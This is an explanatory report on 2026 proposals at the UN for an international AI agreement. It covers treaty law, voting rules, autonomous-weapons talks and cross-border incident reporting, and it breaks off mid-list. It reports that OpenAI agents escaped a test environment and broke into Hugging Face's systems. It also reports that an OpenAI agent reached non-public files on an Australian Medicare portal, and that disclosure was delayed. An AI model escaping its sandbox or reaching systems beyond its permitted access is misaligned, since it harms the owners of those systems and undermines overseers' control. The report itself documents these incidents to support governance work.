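# Proposals at the United Nations for an international AI treaty: incident reports, risk management and human control of weapons

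## How the United Nations makes agreements on new technology

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would accept common rules for how their companies and armed forces build and use the technology. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups have proposed such agreements in several forums of the United Nations (UN), and the number of proposals grew sharply in September 2026. Some would have states report serious AI accidents to one another, and others would keep people in charge of weapons. As of early December 2026, governments are not negotiating a general AI treaty. They are holding talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The mandate for these talks runs to 2028, and governments have not agreed whether the talks should end in a treaty.

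The UN has no parliament that can pass laws for its 193 member states. The technology news site The Stack wrote in July 2026 that states usually negotiate treaties at the UN, that each state then chooses whether to ratify them and write them into its own law, and that the UN has very little direct power to enforce them. A proposal's potential effect therefore depends a good deal on its legal form and on the voting rule of the forum that takes it up.

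### Legal forms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. An agreement that meets its definition is a treaty even if it is called a convention, a pact or an accord. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording, and governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, as large treaties normally do, a state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to the obligations themselves when it ratifies. The treaty enters into force on the date it sets or when its conditions are met, often a fixed number of ratifications. If it sets no date or condition, every negotiating state must consent first. The parties must then carry out the treaty in good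 faith, and they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

A state that does not join a treaty has no duties under it. A state that joins may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undermine the treaty's purpose. Parties can also leave on the treaty's terms. These rules matter especially for AI because so few countries lead the field. In September 2026, Arab News called the United States and China the two dominant players in AI development. If either country stayed out of an AI treaty, the treaty would create no duties for its government or for the companies under its laws. Even if a country joined, the treaty's duties on AI developers would normally bind its companies only through national legislation.

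A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a further treaty with its own ratification, so a state can accept the framework and decline the protocol. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the ozone layer as the standard example. States agreed a general convention in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which set specific obligations on the substances that destroy ozone. According to the guide, this method makes treaties simpler and faster to conclude, but a framework without protocols may impose few obligations on its parties. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, also works through protocols, including those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become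 another CCW protocol.

Governments issue political declarations to make public commitments that are not legally binding. They often choose the word "declaration" to signal this, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but some declarations are treaties, such as the British-Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong of 1984. Texts without legal force can still matter. Parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 later became binding as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. A more modest example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, adopted in 2021 and which is not legally binding. According to *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, UNESCO asks its 193 members to report regularly on what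 they do under the recommendation, and by early 2026 it had helped more than 40 countries assess their readiness for AI.

Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, may discuss almost any international question, but its resolutions on such questions only make recommendations to states. Its decisions have more effect inside the UN, where it can create new bodies and approve budgets. It can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for states to join, as it did with the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989. The vote settles only the treaty's wording, and states become legally bound by ratifying it.

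### Who can block a decision

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The United Nations Charter gives each member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for decisions on important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security. Most other questions need only a simple majority. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where all members sit and a simple majority decides. The full Assembly then makes a second decision.

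A few opponents can do little to stop a resolution in that committee, as a 2023 vote on autonomous weapons shows. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how a group of states led by Austria brought the subject before the committee in October of that year. On 1 November the committee approved their resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against and China abstained. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted in favour, on condition that the text referred to the CCW's expert group as the main forum. The resolution asked for little more than a report by the UN Secretary-General on governments' views, and it put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

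The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision on substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, which gives those decisions a force that no Assembly resolution has. The Council could in principle impose a duty on every state without waiting for states to ratify a treaty, provided that no permanent member vetoed it.

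In the CCW, any party can stop a decision by objecting, while a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. This consensus rule rests on long practice. For the treaty's Second Review Conference, a United Nations preparatory committee recommended a statement affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. An objection need not concern weapons. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes the parties' annual meeting of November 2024, at which Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the role of observers. The parties met informally for three days instead. Varella writes for the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty, and her account is openly critical of Russia.

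More often, the rule weakens a text. According to Boulanin, the chair of the expert group proposed in May 2023 that states must not use autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they could not anticipate and control. Russia wanted this sentence removed. The group could agree only that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with the laws of war, which Boulanin calls rather tautological.

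A hypothetical vote shows how the forums differ. Suppose that 150 of the UN's 193 members support a text calling for human control over autonomous weapons, 3 oppose it and 40 abstain. All three opponents belong to the CCW, and one is a permanent member of the Security Council. Suppose also that the other fourteen Council members support the text, and that each government takes the same position in every forum.

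| Forum | Rule | Outcome | What states then owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | Majority of those voting | Passes, 150 to 3 | Nothing; the draft goes on to the full Assembly |
| General Assembly | Two thirds of those voting, here 102 of 153 | Passes, 150 to 3 | No legal duty, because the text is a recommendation |
| Treaty conference | Two thirds of those voting, unless the conference chooses another rule | Adopts the treaty text, 150 to 3 | Duties only for states that ratify, once the treaty is in force |
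| Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Fails, 14 to 1 | Nothing; a binding decision would have covered all UN members |
| CCW | No party objects | Fails | Nothing |

The General Assembly does not count abstentions when it calculates a two-thirds majority. Even if it did, the text would pass, because it would have at least the 129 votes needed for two thirds of all 193 members. If the permanent member also abstained, the text would pass in the Security Council too, because the Council's settled practice is not to treat an abstention as a veto. The CCW would still reach no decision, because two states would still object.

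Supporters whose text is blocked in a consensus forum can therefore take it to one that votes and get it adopted as a treaty. But outside the Security Council, a state is bound only by rules it accepts, so the treaty would not bind the three opponents unless they joined it. Those opponents may be the states whose weapons worried the supporters.

### Why AI has a weapons track and a general track

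UN diplomacy on AI began with weapons. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, published *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which dealt with what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Heyns accepted that such machines might comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, but he doubted that anyone could be held properly to account for what the machines did. He also asked whether it was wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however well it performed, and argued that a human should make that decision and take responsibility for it.

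His case for acting early was more practical. Little is known about a technology's risks before it exists, but once states have invested in it, vested interests make it harder to control. He therefore asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons until governments had agreed an international framework, and he wanted a panel of experts to propose one within a year. He also recognized a continuing difficulty in regulating these weapons, which is that they combine technologies with many other uses, so rules may have to address how people use the technologies instead of the technologies themselves.

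On 30 May 2013 the Human Rights Council debated the report. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this as the first discussion of fully autonomous weapons by states in an international forum. The question, which concerned the right to life, then passed to arms-control diplomats working under the consensus rule. Later in 2013 the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the talks opened in 2014. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the discussions since 2017.

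Boulanin judges that for about ten years, governments and experts looked at AI's effects on peace and security almost exclusively through autonomous weapons. That changed in 2023. On 18 July, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to AI. Arab News reported that China wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it for censorship or repression. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear, chemical or biological material because powerful models were already in public hands and could move around the world almost without trace. He added that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. The Council returned to AI in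 later years, including at a 2024 meeting chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, both more modest than an agency with inspectors. Member states agreed to create them in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiation, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some developing countries had distrusted talk of AI safety and asked whether it was a way to deny them the technology. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for both bodies, without a vote, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution lists closing gaps in computing power and skills alongside safety.

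The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the vote as 117 in favour and two against. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either of the two opposing states could have blocked the appointments.

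Governments, companies and other organisations discuss the Panel's report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026 with about 4,000 delegates, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. The Stack reported signs that UN leaders would press for the New York meeting to start considering a treaty. Under the narrower mandate from the UN General Assembly, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about priority areas, which then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use those understandings as a basis for treaty negotiations, but they would need a new decision to open them.

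The same resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, which separates their work from the weapons talks under the CCW. A company's report that its model had escaped its controls would belong to the Dialogue, while a missile that selects its own target belongs to the CCW. Some cases fit neither body well. An AI model that can break into computer networks can be a commercial product or a weapon, depending on the setting. AI used to control nuclear forces falls outside both the Dialogue's mandate and the CCW, which covers conventional weapons. The General Assembly and the Security Council can address both civilian and military AI, though the Assembly does so through recommendations and the Council's decisions are subject to the veto.

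### Dates

Weapons track:

- April 2013: Heyns calls for national moratoria; the Human Rights Council debates his report in May.
- 2014: informal expert talks begin under the CCW.
- December 2016: the CCW's parties create the Group of Governmental Experts.
- November 2023: the First Committee approves its resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5.
- November 2026: the CCW's parties hold a conference in Geneva on the future of the talks.

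General track:

- July 2023: the Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- September 2024: member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- August 2025: the General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- February 2026: the Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members.
- July 2026: the Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- September 2026: heads of AI companies brief the Security Council.
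- May 2027: the second Global Dialogue is due in New York.

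## What the proposals of 2026 would put into an agreement

Political leaders, company heads and scientists made several proposals for an AI agreement at the UN in September 2026, in speeches and short statements. Nobody presented the articles of a treaty. The proposals cover subjects such as incident reports and tests, but what a company or government would have to do depends largely on terms that nobody has yet defined.

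### Prohibitions: the Red Lines call of 2025

Campaigners launched a forerunner of these proposals, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN in New York on 22 September 2025. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would forbid in all circumstances. Armangau (2025) reported for Euronews that the signatories included Nobel Prize winners, European lawmakers, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them robustly.

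The call itself contains no red lines. Gizmodo mocked the omission in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* and said the call's only concrete part was the outline of an agreement: a list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee the rest. The campaign did publish examples of red lines, which, according to the news site CoinGeek, included bans on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

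The organisers deliberately left such lines out of the call because they were unsure of the right wording and thought governments would have to settle it in a dedicated negotiation. The wording would determine, for example, whether a ban on "uncontrolled release" covers a company that publishes a model which somebody else then turns into a hacking tool.

The legal form is also open. Armangau said the campaign sought binding rules, but the English text uses only the term "international agreement", and the French version uses "political agreement", which need not be a treaty. As of early December 2026, a few weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments have concluded neither kind of agreement.

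### Oversight: the Finland-Norway call and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026 Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call for control of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before a company deploys a model, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
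- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that trigger further duties.

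Much of this depends on decisions that the leaders left for later. They addressed their demand for mandatory tests to companies, but a test is mandatory only if some authority can require it. They did not say who would approve the evaluators or whether a company could release a model that had failed. The clause on incidents does not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The text also does not specify any thresholds.

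Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and governments have agreed to treat this ability as a threshold. Under the call, the institution would bring states together to discuss the model. The text does not specify who would inform the institution, whether the company would have to withhold the model until then, or whether the states could do more than talk. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has inspectors and agreements that let them into nuclear sites. The call proposes far less, only that governments explore an institution that would "enable" verification.

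The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call and repeated its request for an institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

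The call is only a political declaration, and the word "binding" does not occur in its text, although The Straits Times described it as a demand for binding government oversight in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Its signatories did not ask companies to slow down, as the same newspaper observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, although several heads of AI companies had called for slower development earlier that month.

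French President Emmanuel Macron raised the subject outside the UN on 9 November, at a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Finland-Norway call among the efforts that led to it. The participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), they also promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and to improve early warning of serious incidents such as cyberattacks or a loss of control. Developers should create ways to shut a model down when necessary.

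OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, so some of the companies that would do the testing and reporting have accepted its commitments directly. Arab48 lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, so only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed at the launch. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that had helped to organise the Red Lines campaign, objected that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The objection is correct about legal force, because a company that broke its promises would not violate any treaty.

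### Requests to the Security Council

On 23 September, two days after the Finland-Norway launch, AI executives and scientists briefed the Security Council at a meeting that France convened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most specific requests. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology, and common global standards for testing whether people can misuse a model or lose control of it. Hürriyet Daily News, in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), adds that he asked for stronger verification and for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

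Much of the proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop or produce biological weapons by any method. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw such work by terrorists and other non-state groups. The new ban would add little unless it also specified what governments must require of AI developers. Developers might, for instance, have to test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and block that help before release.

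Resolution 1540 bound every UN member at once, and Amodei's proposed ban could take the same form. As a guest of the Council, he could not put a draft to a vote, so a member state would have to. At the same meeting, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, and China called for more cross-border cooperation.

The day before the meeting, an OpenAI executive told reporters that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, planned to ask for benchmarks that measure what AI models can do and how well companies' safeguards work, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. At the meeting, Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He also argued that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before, Arab News reported. Benchmarks could supply the measurements that the Finland-Norway call needs for its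 thresholds. They might show that one model breaks into more test networks than another, but governments would still have to decide which score should trigger action and what that action should be.

Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environment and broken into his company's systems, and Hugging Face had made the attack public. But he thought the greatest risk was that a few companies or countries would have more access to powerful AI than everyone else, and he defended openly available models as a remedy. Rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow might worsen that inequality.

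Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race and argued that they had chosen to race, which implies that governments could make them choose differently. Yeni Şafak reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* that he urged governments to establish binding international frameworks rather than rely on self-regulation. The newspaper's paraphrase does not include what the frameworks would contain. Any such request would be Bengio's own, since the Panel may not prescribe policy.

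### A legal framework: Singapore and Türkiye

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the most developed idea of what legal form an agreement could take. In his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, he said that states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed such a convention in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

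Balakrishnan was worried about three dangers: people losing control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political upheaval. He asked for rigorous tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he thought governments could begin with scientific cooperation while they disagreed about regulation. They could develop comparable test methods and find ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders. Later they might need an institution that sets technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for communications, and verifies compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

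He did not share Bengio's confidence that governments could change the race. He said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. This difference affects what belongs in an agreement, because governments that cannot influence the pace of development can only add safeguards to whatever companies build. With that influence, they might also agree on conditions under which development must stop. None of the proposals of September 2026 contains such conditions, although researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power used for AI.

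After the speech, Balakrishnan told reporters that it was too early to conclude whether the framework convention he had suggested was necessary. He wanted all states to have a meaningful role in any agreement, including those without advanced models. He also favoured an approach to international cooperation in general in which willing states form coalitions and others join when they are ready. An AI convention could start this way without the United States or China.

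In his address to the Assembly, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan stressed the need for a common international legal framework for AI. The Straits Times likened this to Singapore's proposal, but the phrase is broader. It could describe a framework convention, a single detailed treaty or national laws written to a common model. Türkiye had joined the Finland-Norway call a few days earlier, so its government supports at least exploring a new institution.

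### What the proposals have in common

The table compares the proposals made at the UN. It leaves out Türkiye, whose reported request concerned only the legal form.

| Provision | Red Lines call, 2025 | Finland-Norway call | Speakers at the Security Council | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Not in the outline | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Amodei: international reporting; Delangue: disclosure standards | Quick reports across borders |
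| Testing | Not in the outline | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Amodei: common global standards; Altman: benchmarks | Rigorous tests before deployment, with comparable methods |
| Thresholds | Outright prohibitions instead | States meet when a model crosses one; levels undefined | None reported | Limits on autonomous systems; levels undefined |
| Verification | Robust and auditable | A new institution would enable it | Amodei: stronger systems | Possibly by an institution with some IAEA functions |
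| New institution | Independent body to oversee the agreement | To be explored | None reported | May be necessary |
| Weapons | Only as examples: nuclear launch, lethal weapons, cyber agents | Nothing specific | Amodei: ban on AI for biological weapons | Concern about weapons of mass destruction; no detailed rule |
| Legal force | Agreement with enforcement; form open | None | Amodei: narrow agreements; Bengio: binding frameworks | Framework convention, to be explored |

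Incident reports and testing have the widest support, and both can start small. Governments can exchange reports without first agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. They would need that agreement to set thresholds, which may explain why no proposal specifies a number or a test score.

The proposals are least coherent on weapons. The Red Lines campaign listed lethal weapons alongside frontier AI, but only in its examples. Finland, Norway and their co-signatories wrote that AI must remain under human control and comply with international law, but did not mention weapons. Balakrishnan asked his audience whether they wanted a human or an AI to control the nuclear button, but proposed no rule on it. Detailed rules on autonomous weapons come from the CCW talks in Geneva. None of these proposals is a draft of a treaty covering incident reports, risk management and human control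 of weapons, so such a treaty would have to combine provisions from several sources.

If one treaty covered incident reports, risk management and human control of weapons, a government willing to report accidents at its AI companies might reject the whole treaty because of a clause on its armed forces. Separate protocols would avoid this, but they would also remove the chance of a bargain in which a government accepts a weapons rule it dislikes in return for testing standards it wants.

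### How a framework convention could grow in stages

An AI framework convention would probably begin with a general objective, such as keeping advanced AI under human control, a regular meeting of the parties and a small secretariat. Each government might report on how it regulates frontier developers and name an office that other governments could contact in an emergency. The UN's existing Scientific Panel could supply the evidence. A first protocol could then define serious incidents and set deadlines for reporting them. A second could require tests and put the capability thresholds in an annex, and a third could cover verification, which requires more trust. Rules on autonomous weapons might go into another protocol or remain with the CCW.

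The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is the best-known treaty of this kind. Governments adopted it in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not define how much warming was dangerous. They accepted a duty to report their emissions, while the industrialised countries agreed only to aim to return theirs to 1990 levels. Stricter duties came later. The ozone treaties are a useful comparison because their results were so different.

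| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | Report emissions |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Binding emission targets for industrialised countries |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | Set a national target and report on progress |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1988 | Cooperate on research and share information |
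| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | Binding limits on ozone-destroying substances |

The climate convention's first binding targets took effect almost thirteen years after the convention was adopted. Part of the delay came from the Kyoto Protocol's conditions for taking effect. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, including industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, signed but never ratified. The remaining countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had about 17 per cent and did not ratify until late 2004.

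A similar condition in an AI protocol could have the same effect. Suppose it required ratification by states whose companies together hold 55 per cent of the computing power used for frontier models. If American companies held more than 45 per cent, the United States could keep the protocol from entering into force by not ratifying it. Without such a condition, the protocol could enter into force sooner, but perhaps only among states with no frontier developers to regulate.

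Kyoto's targets also did not apply to China or India, and Canada withdrew in 2012. The countries that still had targets met them as a group, partly because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had already reduced emissions in eastern Europe. The Paris Agreement took effect in less than a year, but its parties choose their own targets and have no legal duty to achieve them. The United States has left it twice. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. They might have risen further without the treaties, so this figure does not measure the treaties' effect, but governments did not achieve what they set out to do in 1992.

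The framework method can produce binding limits quickly. The ozone treaties went from convention to binding limits in under four years, and every UN member eventually joined. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting substances and could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out, giving them a reason to join. If the parties cannot reach consensus, the protocol lets them tighten existing limits by a vote, without each state having to ratify the change. The climate convention's parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they usually decide by consensus.

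AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies develop frontier models. It is closer to the climate case in money and rivalry, because governments expect AI to bring growth and military advantage, and nobody offers them a safer substitute. Moving at the pace of the climate treaties would be far too slow for AI, given that ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to the technology, is only four years old.

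Negotiators could shorten the process by putting one firm duty, most obviously incident reporting, into the convention itself, as the climate convention did with emissions reports. They could also let the parties update the annex of capability thresholds as models improve, using the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. Each government would then have to accept in advance that other states might tighten the rules for its companies against its wishes, which the leading AI powers would be especially reluctant to do.

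## Reporting serious AI incidents to other states

A reporting duty would oblige a government to tell other governments when an AI system under its authority causes grave harm or nearly does. The information would usually come from a company, because the developer is often the first, and sometimes the only one, to know what its system has done. On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for better reporting. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast and accurate ways to report and classify incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share vulnerabilities.

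On the day of the meeting, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into one of his country's government websites in June, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times of Singapore. His government had learned of the incident less than two weeks earlier.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an internal model on research questions, and the agent was working on one about public spending on medicines. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

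Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time the gap is 83 days.

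The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had held back because it wanted to understand the facts better. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he concluded that it is better to inform the people affected even with partial information. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. In that case, a rule that relied on victims to report would have produced no report.

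### How nuclear, health and aviation reporting work

States already report accidents to one another in other fields, such as nuclear power. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and other countries learned of it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. In response, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months later. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

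The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state responsible must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", but negotiators did not set a deadline in hours. The first notice need only give the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the likely course of the release and any protective measures, and add to this as the emergency develops.

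The rule is weak because the state that has the accident decides whether it applies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Masson and colleagues (2019) traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. It could also have argued that the convention did not require a notice, because the levels measured in the rest of Europe were too low to endanger health.

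The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, cover a wider range of events and set a firmer deadline. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. According to WHO (2023), governments have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events and then 24 hours to notify the organisation.

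It is not entirely clear when the first period, of 48 hours, begins. The United States, India and New Zealand wanted it to begin when a country's designated contact office receives the information, according to WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments. The notification article as governments amended it in 2024, published by the Council of the EU, does not include this change, and the 24 hours still run from the assessment.

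The regulations also let WHO act on information from other sources, as it had to at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. China had not notified WHO. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China supplied information on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. WHO could not penalise the delay, but it could act on the public notice without waiting for China to report the cases.

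Civil aviation has the most developed system for learning from accidents. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if the crash killed or seriously injured anyone, or if it points to a serious technical defect. Annex 13 to the convention extends this requirement to serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. The country must notify "with a minimum of delay" the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based. For larger aircraft it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. A preliminary report follows within 30 days of the accident and a final one within 12 months if possible. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and its investigators do not assign blame.

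This procedure worked after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. American investigators joined the inquiry because Boeing had built the aircraft, a 737 MAX. In early November Boeing and the US regulator warned airlines about faulty sensor readings, and Indonesia published its preliminary report on 28 November, 30 days after the crash. Governments then had the information but did not act on it strongly enough. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying, and on 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia after failures that began in a similar way, killing 157 people.

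### AI rules now in force

Lawmakers disagree about what counts as an AI incident. The think tank The Future Society brought 36 experts together in London in December 2025 to discuss the problem. Its account of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes some definitions that cover only proven damage and others that include near misses. Some cover only malfunctions, while others also include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as fraud with faked video. The experts also disagreed over slow, widespread effects such as job losses, which have no single date or cause to report.

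The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mostly concerned with damage. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
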